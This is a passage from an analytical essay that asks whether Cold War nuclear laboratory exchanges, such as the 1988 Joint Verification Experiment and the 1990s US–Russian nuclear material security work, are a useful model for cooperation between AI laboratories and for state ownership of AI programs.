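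Some of these criticisms apply to laboratory contact more than others. Horowitz and Kahn argue against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programs and depends on the scarcity of nuclear material. Two groups of scientists can compare ways of preventing accidents whether or not anyone controls the supply of chips. The point about gradual value is a stronger objection. If small improvements in performance matter, small disclosures do too, and an AI developer has more reason for caution than a weapons laboratory whose country already had thousands of warheads. The lack of a civil–military division also matters, because the same model may write software for a bank and help plan a cyberattack, so it is hard to discuss one use while keeping silent about the other.

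Hatz accepts most of the differences but still defends the comparison. In her view, nuclear history can provide concepts for describing rivalry, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. The defence is sound, but it does not justify copying the weapons laboratories' cooperation, because a precedent that only helps people imagine options cannot show that a particular kind of contact would work for AI.

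A study in her review, by Jeffrey Ding, compared American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union and Russia to American cooperation with China. He found that more complex safety technologies took more trust and closer technical work to share, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Nuclear history therefore gives some support to the opponents of contact, at least where AI safety methods are complex.

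### What each position predicts

Some evidence against the case for state programs would also support the view that state ownership hinders contact. One example would be laboratories opening channels while their governments held back. If state ownership does hinder contact, secrecy rules should also have kept out useful people and subjects that both groups of scientists wanted to include, and political quarrels should have closed the laboratories' channels while universities and private experts kept meeting. The view would look much weaker if official channels outlasted private ones.

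Opponents of contact would expect the laboratories to have achieved little that treaties, money and intelligence services could not have achieved without them, and visitors to have learned things their hosts meant to keep secret. They would expect any successes to have depended on conditions that AI lacks, such as explosions that instruments can measure, safety devices with no commercial value, or a partner as short of money as Russia was in 1992. Exchanges that made warheads or nuclear material safer without helping either country design better weapons would be evidence against the opponents' view.

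The history offers more direct evidence about contact than about ownership. There were no private weapons laboratories to compare with the state ones, so evidence about ownership has to come from differences in how much independence the state laboratories had. On contact, evidence that the nuclear exchanges failed would remove the model's main support, but an opponent could accept that they succeeded and still reply that AI is different.

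## Did contact between scientists produce agreement? The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

Of all the exchanges between the weapons laboratories, the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) is the most clearly connected to a treaty. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet specialists each measured one nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which had gone unratified since 1974, entered into force. This sequence suggests that contact works, but the scientists may only have carried out what their leaders had already decided. The two governments had agreed to hold the experiment before their weapons scientists went into the field, and a private American group had set up instruments near the Soviet test site in 1986.

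### A limit of 150 kilotons

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974, a month before Nixon resigned. They wanted their summit to produce an agreement but could not finish one on strategic weapons in time. The treaty limited the yield of an underground test, meaning the energy it releases, to 150 kilotons. That equals 150,000 tons of TNT, or roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

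The 150-kiloton limit came out of bargaining within the American government. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. American officials probably chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons development.

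Both countries said they were observing the limit, but neither had yet ratified the treaty. President Carter wanted to ban all nuclear tests and saw little point in pushing for a partial limit. Presidents Reagan and Bush opposed a complete ban and insisted on better verification of the existing limit before they would discuss a stricter one. The two countries carried out about 500 underground explosions in the 14 years before ratification.

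### Estimating a yield from far away

An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure the height of the first waves to reach distant stations, known as P waves, and combine the readings into a magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with a formula of this form:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that seismologists estimate from past explosions of known yield. Because the scale is logarithmic, errors multiply instead of adding. If a method has an uncertainty factor of two, 95 percent of its measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 kilotons (150 ÷ 2) and 300 kilotons (150 × 2). With an error of 30 percent, or a factor of 1.3, the range is about 115 to 195 kilotons.

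The bias correction caused much of the trouble. American seismologists had derived their formula from tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy of seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk is colder and transmits the waves well, so an explosion there looks bigger than an equal one in Nevada. The same thing happens in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton American test in 1965.

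The US Air Force, which monitored Soviet tests, at first reported many of them as well over the limit. In 1977 its scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet explosion. Van der Vink and Paine blame this choice for the Reagan administration's repeated charge that the Soviet Union had "likely" broken the treaty. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treats Soviet violations as established and complains that the treaty has no guarantees of verification.

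Many seismologists disagreed. In January 1987 Sykes concluded in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* that Americans had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that the Soviet Union was complying. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reached the same conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but the same methods put about as many American tests over it. When a country tests right at a limit, about half its explosions will measure slightly above it.

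Defense officials also told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have reached 300. This was possible, but a government planning to cheat could not have counted on such a low estimate. With an uncertainty factor of two, a 300-kiloton explosion has less than 1 chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. If the errors in separate tests are independent, a country that cheated twice would have about 1 chance in 1,600 of escaping notice both times.

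A wrong bias correction is more serious than random error because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, however many tests seismologists record. To fix the correction, they needed to know the yield of an explosion at the Soviet site independently of the seismic data. The 1974 treaty provided for the two countries to exchange yields and other data on past tests, but it gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, and the exchange would happen only after ratification. The Americans would not ratify until they could measure Soviet tests better, which the data would have helped them do.

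### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration's answer was CORRTEX, short for Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the explosion. Instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave. Analysts estimate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock, using a formula fitted to past American tests. Specialists call this a hydrodynamic measurement.

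Officials described CORRTEX as a direct measurement and therefore more accurate than seismology. Van der Vink and Paine reply that both methods infer the yield from movement in the ground, so both depend on the rock. Near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends heavily on which few milliseconds of the record analysts use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, a wide section of the record gave estimates from about 45 to 175 kilotons. A narrower section gave 45 to 75, with an average close to the true figure, but analysts knew which section to use because they had experience testing in that rock.

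Seismologists could improve their own estimates by combining several kinds of waves. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined estimate has a factor of K^(1/√Z). Two methods that are each good to a factor of two therefore give about 1.6, and three give 1.5. This reduces only random error, so a site would still need calibration, meaning measurements of explosions there whose yield is known. With calibration, the Office of Technology Assessment expected seismic estimates of Soviet tests to become as good as those of American ones. The competing claims, applied to a 150-kiloton explosion, were these:

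| Method | Claimed uncertainty factor | Range for a true yield of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| P waves alone, as US officials described seismic monitoring | 2 | 75–300 |
| Several kinds of seismic waves, in the view of most seismologists | 1.5 | 100–225 |
| Several kinds of seismic waves at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| CORRTEX, for tests above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115–195 |

On these figures, CORRTEX was unnecessary for routine monitoring. It also required foreign crews at every test and could not detect a secret one, because its cable had to be buried near the bomb beforehand. The Office of Technology Assessment did think it would be useful for calibrating seismic monitoring. One or two on-site measurements would give yields that the Americans had checked for themselves, and seismic stations could measure the other tests.

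Van der Vink and Paine go further, arguing that verification was largely a pretext. In their view, officials who wanted to keep testing promoted CORRTEX because it drew attention away from a complete ban, which it was useless for verifying. The critics of CORRTEX were a fairly small circle. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment study, and Paine worked for an organization that campaigned against testing. But Frank Gaffney, an opponent of a test ban who had just left a senior Pentagon post, also supported the charge. He wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw the method's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would help hold off demands for a ban.

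### The private stations of 1986

The organization was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group better known for suing the government. Thomas Cochran, the physicist who ran its nuclear program, describes in the CNDSI Oral History Project's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026) how NRDC came to work in the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev had suspended Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration answered that nobody could verify such a halt. Cochran thought of placing seismic stations around the Nevada Test Site, but realized no foundation would fund a project that monitored only one country, so he proposed stations in both.

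His first approach, through the Soviet embassy in Washington, failed. A young diplomat there insisted that Cochran's letters also call on Reagan to join the test moratorium. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, had better luck with Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who arranged a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. The visitors and Velikhov's staff drafted an agreement in an afternoon, and the two sides signed it that evening. Velikhov did not have all the permissions he needed and, according to Cochran, never got them.

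In New York, three foundations gave half a million dollars each. The Americans returned to Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, but learned that they could not go to the test site. Cochran and a Soviet colleague got around this with a memorandum stating that the research did not require recording weapons tests. The team set up its first instruments at Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the site, and later ran three stations in the area. The Soviet side set off chemical explosions of known size to help calibrate the region. One station clearly recorded an explosion equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT from 255 kilometres away.

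The US government neither supported the project nor stopped it. The deputy secretary of state sent a short letter asking the group to keep American policy in mind, which the NRDC took as permission. When Soviet scientists wanted to visit the matching stations in Nevada, Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, demanded that they first go to Los Alamos for a presentation on CORRTEX as a condition of their visas. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea even though officials were complaining that seismologists had no data from inside the country.

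The NRDC's work with Velikhov's academy is good evidence that a private body can open a technical channel while its own government holds back. The first readings came only about two months after the workshop, partly because Velikhov was willing to take risks. His academy was a state institution, but it did not design weapons. As a private body, the NRDC could show that American instruments worked in Kazakhstan and that Moscow would tolerate them, but it could not bring its instruments to a nuclear test or learn the secret yields of earlier ones.

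### Two governments agree on an experiment

Official specialists had also begun talking. At a meeting in Geneva in July 1986, each side shared data on the measurement technique it favoured. At the Reykjavik summit that October, Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on abolishing nuclear weapons, but Hecker told Phippen that they did decide their countries would work together more. In September 1987 the foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed in principle to a verification experiment, though Washington still wanted to use CORRTEX and Moscow wanted seismology.

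Shultz and Shevardnadze settled this on 9 December 1987, at a summit in Washington. Each country could measure one or two explosions at the other's test site, with yields between 100 and 150 kilotons, by either method. The Soviet Union had objected that a cable so close to the bomb might let the Americans spy on the bomb's design. It had now dropped its political objections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that, after the moratorium failed to win over Washington, Soviet negotiators mainly wanted "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations, because they hoped for larger arms reductions elsewhere.

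Delegations visited each other's sites in January 1988, and workers raised the Soviet flag over the Nevada Test Site. Soviet technicians were working there by April, before Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the formal JVE agreement in Moscow on 30 May. On 28 June the two sides exchanged the yields of five past explosions each, along with geological data and rock samples from their sites. Troy Wade of the Department of Energy told reporters that American officials had never seen Soviet yields before. Specialists could now compare their estimates with the yields the Soviet side reported.

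The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* describes strict rules for the visitors and their hosts. Americans could not go inside the orange plastic fence around the Soviet trailers without an invitation, and each side could search the other's belongings. On 17 July Soviet inspectors found tools, wire and samples of soil and rock in crates that three Americans had packed at Semipalatinsk. One was a US official and the other two worked for private contractors. The US government called it a misunderstanding, the three did not go back, and the experiment continued.

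### Kearsarge and Semipalatinsk

The Nevada test, named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Los Alamos had chosen a device with a yield close to 150 kilotons, which workers placed more than 600 metres underground. Hecker waited in a control room 30 miles away with seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists, according to Discover. He later recalled that he feared the embarrassment of a 200-kiloton explosion, but feared a failure more because it would have made the whole American arsenal look unreliable.

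The device worked, but the Washington Post reported that the official measurement, made with CORRTEX, put the yield at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, which it said was the planned yield, and ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". US officials insisted that the test had complied with the treaty.

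If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX read 11 to 16 percent too high, well within the 30 percent margin of error its supporters had claimed, so the result does not discredit the method. But it does undermine the way American officials had interpreted Soviet tests, because they now had to explain that a reading above 150 kilotons could come from an explosion below that limit.

American military transport planes flew the equipment for the second test to Kazakhstan, and the Soviet side let the Americans use their own rig to drill the hole for their cable. The explosion took place on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined measurements of two kinds of seismic waves from the explosion and calculated a yield of 113 kilotons, very close to the hydrodynamic measurements on site. Their uncertainty factor was 1.62 at the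 95 percent level, almost exactly what the formula predicts for two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two.

The methods agreed, which supported the seismologists, but their estimate ranged from about 70 to 183 kilotons, so it could not prove on its own that this test had complied. Sykes and Ekstrom thought the comparison confirmed their earlier conclusions about past Soviet tests. Others could not fully check those conclusions because the US government refused to publish the yields of the Semipalatinsk explosion or the five earlier Soviet tests, although Soviet officials had apparently been willing to release them.

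### From the experiment to the treaty

Negotiators in Geneva worked out new verification rules, and both governments accepted on-site measurement. In February 1990 the Bush administration, in its first report on Soviet compliance, dropped the claim of "likely" violations and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September, the Soviet Union also ratified the treaty, and it entered into force before the end of the year.

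The new right to measure Soviet tests came almost too late to use, because the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, a month after the Senate's vote. The treaty had also lost much of its military importance, because both countries had tested larger designs before the limit applied and more accurate missiles had reduced the need for very large warheads. The lasting achievement was the precedent of two rival nuclear powers accepting each other's instruments at their most secret sites.

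### Did the scientists make the treaty possible?

Participants tend to say that contact between scientists did produce agreement. Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* presents the experiment as the step that allowed the two sides to agree on verification rules and so ratify the treaty. The technical argument for this view is sound. The Americans had no reason to trust a yield that Moscow announced, and distant seismic stations could not by themselves remove a systematic error from their yield estimates. The joint experiment let American specialists measure the yield at the Soviet site themselves. Diplomats also needed weapons scientists to judge whether a cable ten metres from a bomb would reveal its design.

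The dates suggest that the leaders had already decided. Shultz and Shevardnadze agreed in principle in September 1987, and the Soviet Union accepted CORRTEX in December, before the weapons scientists had visited each other's test sites. Expert opinion had done little to change American policy until then. A Livermore specialist told the Senate in February 1987 that Soviet tests were consistent with the limit, but the administration repeated its charge of "likely" violations in June 1988. The United States had softened the charge by 1990, but by then it also had a new president and better relations with the Soviet Union.

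According to Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, rather than the measurements. At a steakhouse after the Kearsarge test, one of his colleagues told Hecker that the two sides should do joint science next, and this proposal led towards the exchanges of the 1990s. These are claims about what followed the JVE, and they do not show that contact produced the treaty.

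The NRDC project brought scientists together well before the foreign ministers agreed on anything, which complicates the order of events. Mikhailov had sat silently through the 1986 workshop in Moscow. The project may have helped by showing that the Soviet Union would let Americans put instruments near a test site, but Gorbachev's wider policy of openness could explain both that permission and the later official one. Political leaders probably decided that there would be an agreement, and the scientists made it possible for both sides to check it. The measurements would have had little effect without that political decision, but they gave the Senate a much stronger reason to change its mind about verification.

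If contact between experts was what mattered, their institutions did not need to be state-owned. The NRDC was private, and the Los Alamos scientists worked for the University of California. The experts needed knowledge of the explosions and permission to share some of it. State institutions could also be poor judges of their own treaties. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the American agencies responsible for deciding whether a test limit was verifiable opposed further limits. They suspect that Soviet weapons scientists welcomed CORRTEX for a similar reason, because it might hold off a complete ban. This is speculation, but it suggests that the shared profession valued by supporters of state programs carries a risk. Rival laboratories may find it easiest to agree on whatever lets both continue their work.

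If the leaders' decision was what mattered, government control becomes much more important. The Kearsarge explosion took place about eight months after the December 1987 agreement, and no private owner could refuse entry or delay the work to protect a trade secret. This supports the argument that a state program can keep its government's promises. But the American government relied on its control of the bombs, the test site and the secrecy rules, while contractors employed many of the people involved. For AI, a comparable power would be the legal authority to admit foreign specialists to a data centre. A government could give itself that authority without owning the company that runs the centre.

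## Did state ownership or laboratory independence make the 1990s exchange work?

The American and Russian governments owned the weapons laboratories throughout the 1990s exchanges, yet the work moved quickly in some years and almost stopped in others. Constant ownership cannot explain that difference. The laboratories' freedom to choose projects, sign contracts and spend money also varied, so comparing those years is a way to test whether independence matters.

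### Offers from the closed cities

Soviet weapons scientists proposed joint research before the Cold War had ended. Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of VNIIEF both used high explosives to compress magnetic fields, making them extremely strong for an instant. Fowler first saw Pavlovskii's name in 1965, on papers for a conference that the Soviet authorities did not let Pavlovskii attend. The two did not meet until 1982. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round table of the laboratory's staff, Fowler remembers a friendship in which "each of us was trying to get information from the other". Los Alamos had copied one of Pavlovskii's generators at the request of the US Air Force, and Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans had not just ordered one from him.

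In June 1989 Pavlovskii wrote to Fowler that it was "high time to think about a joint program". Explosive methods could already produce magnetic fields of about 16 million gauss, roughly 30 million times the Earth's, and he expected reaching 20 or 30 million to be expensive and complicated. Fowler took the letter back to Los Alamos, but "there was no way to respond".

When American weapons scientists first visited the closed cities in 1990, their hosts gave them written proposals and lists of possible topics. In September 1991, weeks after the failed coup against Gorbachev, a group from VNIIEF travelled to Moscow to give the Los Alamos physicist Irvin Lindemuth a formal proposal at his hotel. Lindemuth recalls in *Reminiscenses of Russia* (2017) that he received the last signature on his travel approval only the day before he left the United States. In his trip report he urged a quick response,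 partly because VNIIEF might otherwise offer the technology to China.

Scientists were proposing joint work well before American money was available, which supports the argument that a shared profession made the exchange work. The Soviet institutes, which reported directly to a ministry, also seem to have been freer to make offers than contractor-operated Los Alamos was to accept them.

In December 1991, Hecker persuaded the energy secretary, James Watkins, to approve the laboratory directors' visits of February 1992. Hecker argued that Soviet weapons scientists might sell their knowledge to countries or groups that wanted a bomb, and that joint research would give them a reason not to. But Watkins limited the laboratories to basic science because official talks on nuclear security had already begun.

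### Contracts between laboratories

*Striking a Balance*, political scientist Caitlin Talmadge's 2005 study of the nuclear material security work, describes how the laboratories used this limited permission. In October 1992 Los Alamos and VNIIEF signed a contract for experiments with very strong magnetic fields and pulsed power, the release of stored energy in a very short burst. Los Alamos paid VNIIEF directly for the work. The Department of Energy endorsed the project and helped with travel permits but gave no money. The early funds came from the directors' discretionary budget, which Talmadge's endnotes describe as a fixed percentage of the laboratory's total budget.

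In January 1994 the directors of Los Alamos and VNIIEF signed an umbrella contract with general terms, so their scientists could add projects without renegotiating the same clauses. US government aid to Russia moved much more slowly. Matthew Bunn's *Cooperation to Secure Nuclear Stockpiles* (2006) describes a process that required agreements between governments, then between agencies, then contracts for each project. Money flowed only after that, and most of it went to American companies.

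Bunn, who advised the White House on nuclear materials in the mid-1990s, also says that few people had to approve the laboratories' plans. American laboratory officials discussed them with one official at the Department of Energy and one at the State Department, and went ahead if neither objected. In Moscow, hardly anyone besides Viktor Mikhailov, by then minister of atomic energy, appears to have known about the contacts.

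The first joint experiment took place at Sarov in September 1993. Los Alamos and VNIIEF eventually ran more than 25 joint experimental campaigns and produced over 400 papers, according to *Lab-to-Lab*. Livermore and VNIITF signed their first contracts in 1994, for work on hot plasmas and X-ray lasers. The permitted subjects remained fairly narrow until 1996, when a protocol between the two governments allowed all six weapons laboratories to work together on computing, experiments and materials.

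### Nuclear material security from 1994

The strongest evidence for laboratory independence comes from nuclear material security, because the governments and the laboratories both attempted it. Official talks began in early 1992 with about $10 million from the new Nunn–Lugar program. An unnamed senior American official told one researcher that formal channels allowed only one significant exchange every few months. Russian negotiators were suspicious and did not want to admit to a problem. They did not agree until September 1993 to let the Americans help secure one production line at Elektrostal, near Moscow. The line handled low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb. The plant also held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but that part of the site stayed closed to the project.

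In early 1993 Hecker wrote to the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, about the need for better control of Russian nuclear material. A year later he still had no answer. In April 1994 Charles Curtis, the new under-secretary, told him to go ahead and promised to find the money. Mikhailov gave his approval after a weekend of telephone calls. Within six weeks Hecker signed six contracts at Sarov, and construction of a model security system began there within another two months.

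The Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow, moved even faster because it did not answer to Mikhailov's ministry. Its Building 116 held enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb behind a decrepit, overgrown fence. By the end of 1994 the laboratories had installed new fences, cameras, intrusion alarms, nuclear material detectors and vault-type storage there. The whole effort that year cost less than $2 million.

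Bunn attributes the difference in speed to incentives. Officials in the government talks did not benefit from better security at a particular site, and they risked their careers if secrets leaked or money disappeared. The Russian scientists got interesting work, money and their peers' respect, so they lobbied their own government for permission. Hecker summed up the method as "you work your government, we'll work our government". The Russians also brought officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, into the early planning, which made a later veto less likely.

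In February 1995, specialists from nuclear facilities all over Russia came to see a demonstration at Kurchatov, and some then pressed Moscow for similar projects. Rose Gottemoeller, who worked on Russia at the US National Security Council, told Talmadge that the Americans had stopped knocking on the ministry's door when "suddenly Minatom was knocking on our door". (Minatom was the Russian atomic energy ministry.)

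Talmadge rates each site's significance by the type and amount of nuclear material there, and its sensitivity by the work done there. On her ratings, the two programs compare as follows:

| Russian sites where work had begun by 1997 | Laboratory-run program | Government-run program |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 9 | 17 |
| High significance | 5 | 1 |
| Moderate significance | 4 | 7 |
| Low significance | 0 | 9 |
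| High sensitivity | 3 | 1 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the laboratories' advantage, because some of the gap reflects how the work was divided. The government program dealt mainly with civilian sites and the laboratory program mainly with military ones. But the government negotiators got less than they wanted. At Elektrostal, they tried for over a year to extend the work to the highly enriched uranium.

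The government track also had a success. In 1994 Frank von Hippel, a White House official who had helped arrange the private seismic stations of 1986, suggested that each country show the other part of a plutonium site. The Russians visited Hanford, in Washington State, and the Americans then visited Mayak, in the Urals. The security chief at Mayak said his instructions were to show them exactly as much as the Russians had seen at Hanford. Bunn considers the visits an important breakthrough because they led to work at other sites that held bomb material. Talmadge regards the later insistence on strictly equal access at Mayak as an example of official rigidity. Both have a point, since the equal-access rule got the Americans in but limited what they could see.

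### The years of shared control

Talmadge thinks the program worked best in 1995 and 1996, when the laboratories no longer worked alone. The Department of Energy brought laboratory experts to Washington to help run both tracks and regularly consulted a committee of senior scientists. American and Russian specialists also met in a joint working group. These arrangements left officials free to seek money from Congress. Spending on nuclear material security rose from about $41 million in 1995 to $99 million in 1996 and nearly $115 million in 1997. She therefore recommends that officials set goals, find money and coordinate the work, while scientists negotiate individual projects and oversee them on site.

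Attention from national leaders could help or hurt the exchange. Regular meetings between Vice-President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, forced both nuclear establishments to show progress. But in 1995 the governments decided to prepare a joint report on nuclear security for Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin. American officials insisted that it include the laboratories' tentative plans for Russia's most sensitive sites, before Russian scientists had won support for those plans at home. The Russian bureaucracy promptly struck out the work at the four plants that assembled and dismantled warheads. The laboratories did not regain agreement for that work until the winter of 1997–98, and the presidents never received a final report.

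### Washington takes over

In early 1997, after several of the laboratories' supporters had left the government, mid-level officials at the Department of Energy merged the two programs under their own control. They had serious reasons. The law made the department responsible for the money, and Congress could have withdrawn its support after a single damning audit. Officials told Talmadge that the laboratories had chosen sites almost at random, used different methods in different places and sometimes promoted their own products. Scientists had also scheduled some tasks to build trust rather than to finish a security system quickly. A senior laboratory official conceded that a $300 million program attracts much closer oversight than a $3 million one, and said that a problem at one laboratory leads to harsh measures at all of them.

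In 1998 the department wrote common standards for all sites and set up an American team to review the projects. Both steps were reasonable in principle, but the department consulted no Russians about the standards, did not let them see the finished standards, and then cancelled contracts that did not comply. Officials now negotiated agreements with their Russian counterparts before scientists could plan the work, and travelled with the scientists to supervise them. Hecker complained that within about two years the laboratories went from being "the brains of the program to being the hands". Many experienced Americans left, and each time the Russians had to start again with someone new.

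The most damaging dispute concerned access. American officials wanted to check that Russia was using the equipment they had paid for, but Russian law kept foreigners out of the most sensitive buildings. In 1995 the laboratories had worked out a compromise called "assurances". The Russians would provide photographs and videotapes of the installed equipment, technical reports, and certificates signed by senior officials, so that Americans would not have to enter the buildings. This allowed work to begin in closed buildings at Sarov and Snezhinsk. In the winter of 1997–98 both governments agreed in writing to use the same method at the four warhead plants.

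In September 1999 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that a lack of physical access made it harder to confirm that projects were justified and properly installed. The department then refused to sign new contracts at the six most sensitive sites unless Americans could go inside. It kept this demand even after the two countries signed another agreement that October accepting assurances instead. Bunn calls the demand a blunder and a betrayal of the Russian experts who had argued at home that the Americans would be reliable partners. The demand also confirmed the FSB's suspicion that the Americans mainly wanted to collect intelligence. By early 2006 the only American-funded security equipment at the warhead plants was a set of detectors at the exits, which the laboratories had supplied before the dispute.

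The American officials' concern was still legitimate. A photograph does not prove where it was taken, and a certificate from the organization receiving the money is weak evidence. Bunn suggests embedding encrypted location data in the images, although that would not work where Russia kept the location secret. But the department knew about these weaknesses when it agreed to the assurances, and it could have tried to improve the assurances before it stopped the work.

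The basic research suffered too. The weapons laboratories held five joint workshops on computing between 1992 and 1997, until an official at the Department of Energy barred the use of his office's funds for any more, a decision the Russians did not understand. Lindemuth has argued that Washington repeatedly turned down Russian proposals and broke promises of wider scientific work, such as those that followed the 1996 protocol. He suggests that this may have made Moscow more reluctant in the larger security programs, and could even contribute to a return to nuclear testing. He had spent years on the experiments and may overrate their political importance. Still, the leaders of Russia's weapons complex favoured the scientific work and also oversaw the official programs, so disappointment over the science could plausibly have affected those programs.

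### The Russian navy's program

The program might have slowed even if Washington had left it alone, because the Russian state was also regaining strength. Mikhailov, whose support in Moscow had protected the laboratories' work, resigned in 1998. Vladimir Putin became head of the FSB that year and president in 2000, and the security services tightened their control over foreign visits.

A separate program with the Russian navy helps distinguish the two explanations. In 1995 the navy asked the Kurchatov Institute to help it work with the Americans to secure its nuclear fuel. Four specialists from different American laboratories formed the first team. The Russians insisted on keeping the same Americans throughout, and an influential US senator defended the laboratory that led the work. Russian experts designed and installed the systems, mostly with Russian equipment. Work at a site typically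 finished within two years of the first American visit.

By January 2001, security work had begun at every Russian naval site with nuclear fuel and at 41 of 42 naval warhead sites. American teams had entered every relevant building at the fuel sites, but they still had no access to 73 percent of the relevant buildings at Russia's weapons laboratories. The navy program received less than a tenth of the nearly $500 million that Washington spent on nuclear material security from 1996 to 1999.

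A stronger Russian state cannot fully explain why the main program slowed, because the navy program went well in the same country and years. But the independence of American scientists does not fully explain the navy program's success either. The Russian navy also wanted the work, and its commanders controlled their own sites and were willing to bend rules. Thefts of naval fuel in 1993 gave them a further motive, though Talmadge doubts that the thefts were decisive, because equally serious ones elsewhere did not have the same effect.

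The navy program was also unusually secret. Byron Gardner, who led the American team that improved security at the sites, recalled that its members could not tell even colleagues at their own laboratories what they were doing. This secrecy seems to have protected the work from officials who might have interfered, whereas critics of state AI programs expect secrecy to hinder contact.

### What the participants' accounts can establish

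Gardner's account comes from *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), the main source on the laboratory exchanges. Hecker edited this two-volume collection of more than 90 articles, with testimony from over 100 participants. His later interview has the same title, which comes from Lev Ryabev, a former Russian deputy minister of atomic energy. Ryabev said nuclear dangers were so interconnected that the two countries were "doomed to work on these things together". Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, expects the collection to remain the standard reference for years.

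The book is good evidence of what the scientists did, what they proposed and why they trusted each other. It is weaker evidence that trust caused the success, because people who enjoyed working together are likely to think their friendships mattered. The FSB officers who restricted the work, and the American officials who wanted to control it, had much less reason to contribute to the book. Curtis, whose decision in 1994 let the laboratories begin, calls it "a story of heroes" in his foreword.

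The Russian contributors also had to consider their own government. Evgeny Avrorin and Rady Ilkaev, former heads of the two Russian weapons laboratories, had planned to edit the book with Hecker. In 2015 they told him that political circumstances no longer allowed a joint edition, and they prepared a separate Russian one. Bunn praised the book warmly in *Physics Today*, but he had helped to shape the policy.

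Talmadge provides some balance because she interviewed Department of Energy officials and sets out their complaints. But she also relied heavily on interviews with Hecker and on earlier accounts by participants, and she thanks both Hecker and Bunn for their advice. All three agree that independence worked, but their accounts are not separate evidence for it. The budgets, site lists and access figures are firmer evidence, and they show that the laboratory and navy programs reached sensitive sites faster than the government negotiators did.

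The evidence does not show that the program failed once Washington controlled it. In 2005 Talmadge thought that the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable nuclear material and would need another 13 years to finish. That February, however, Presidents Bush and Putin agreed to speed up the work, and Russia opened more warhead sites. *US-Russian Cooperation to Improve Security for Nuclear Weapons and Materials* (2021) credits the cooperation of 1991–2014 as a whole with dramatic improvements in nuclear security.

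### What ownership and independence each contributed

State ownership gave the laboratories a subject for cooperation and officials who could authorize it. Only the laboratories and a few other state bodies held the bomb material, and no private institute could have signed a contract to guard plutonium at Sarov. The NRDC had worked near a Soviet test site in 1986 without American government backing, but it could not have gone inside a weapons laboratory. Officials could also act very quickly, as when Mikhailov approved the security work over a weekend.

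However, ownership did not make governments keep their promises. The Department of Energy owned its laboratories and controlled their budgets, yet it broke a written agreement they had negotiated. This seriously weakens the argument that a state program can deliver what its government has promised, because the same authority lets the government go back on the promise. A private contractor with a signed agreement might have been able to sue.

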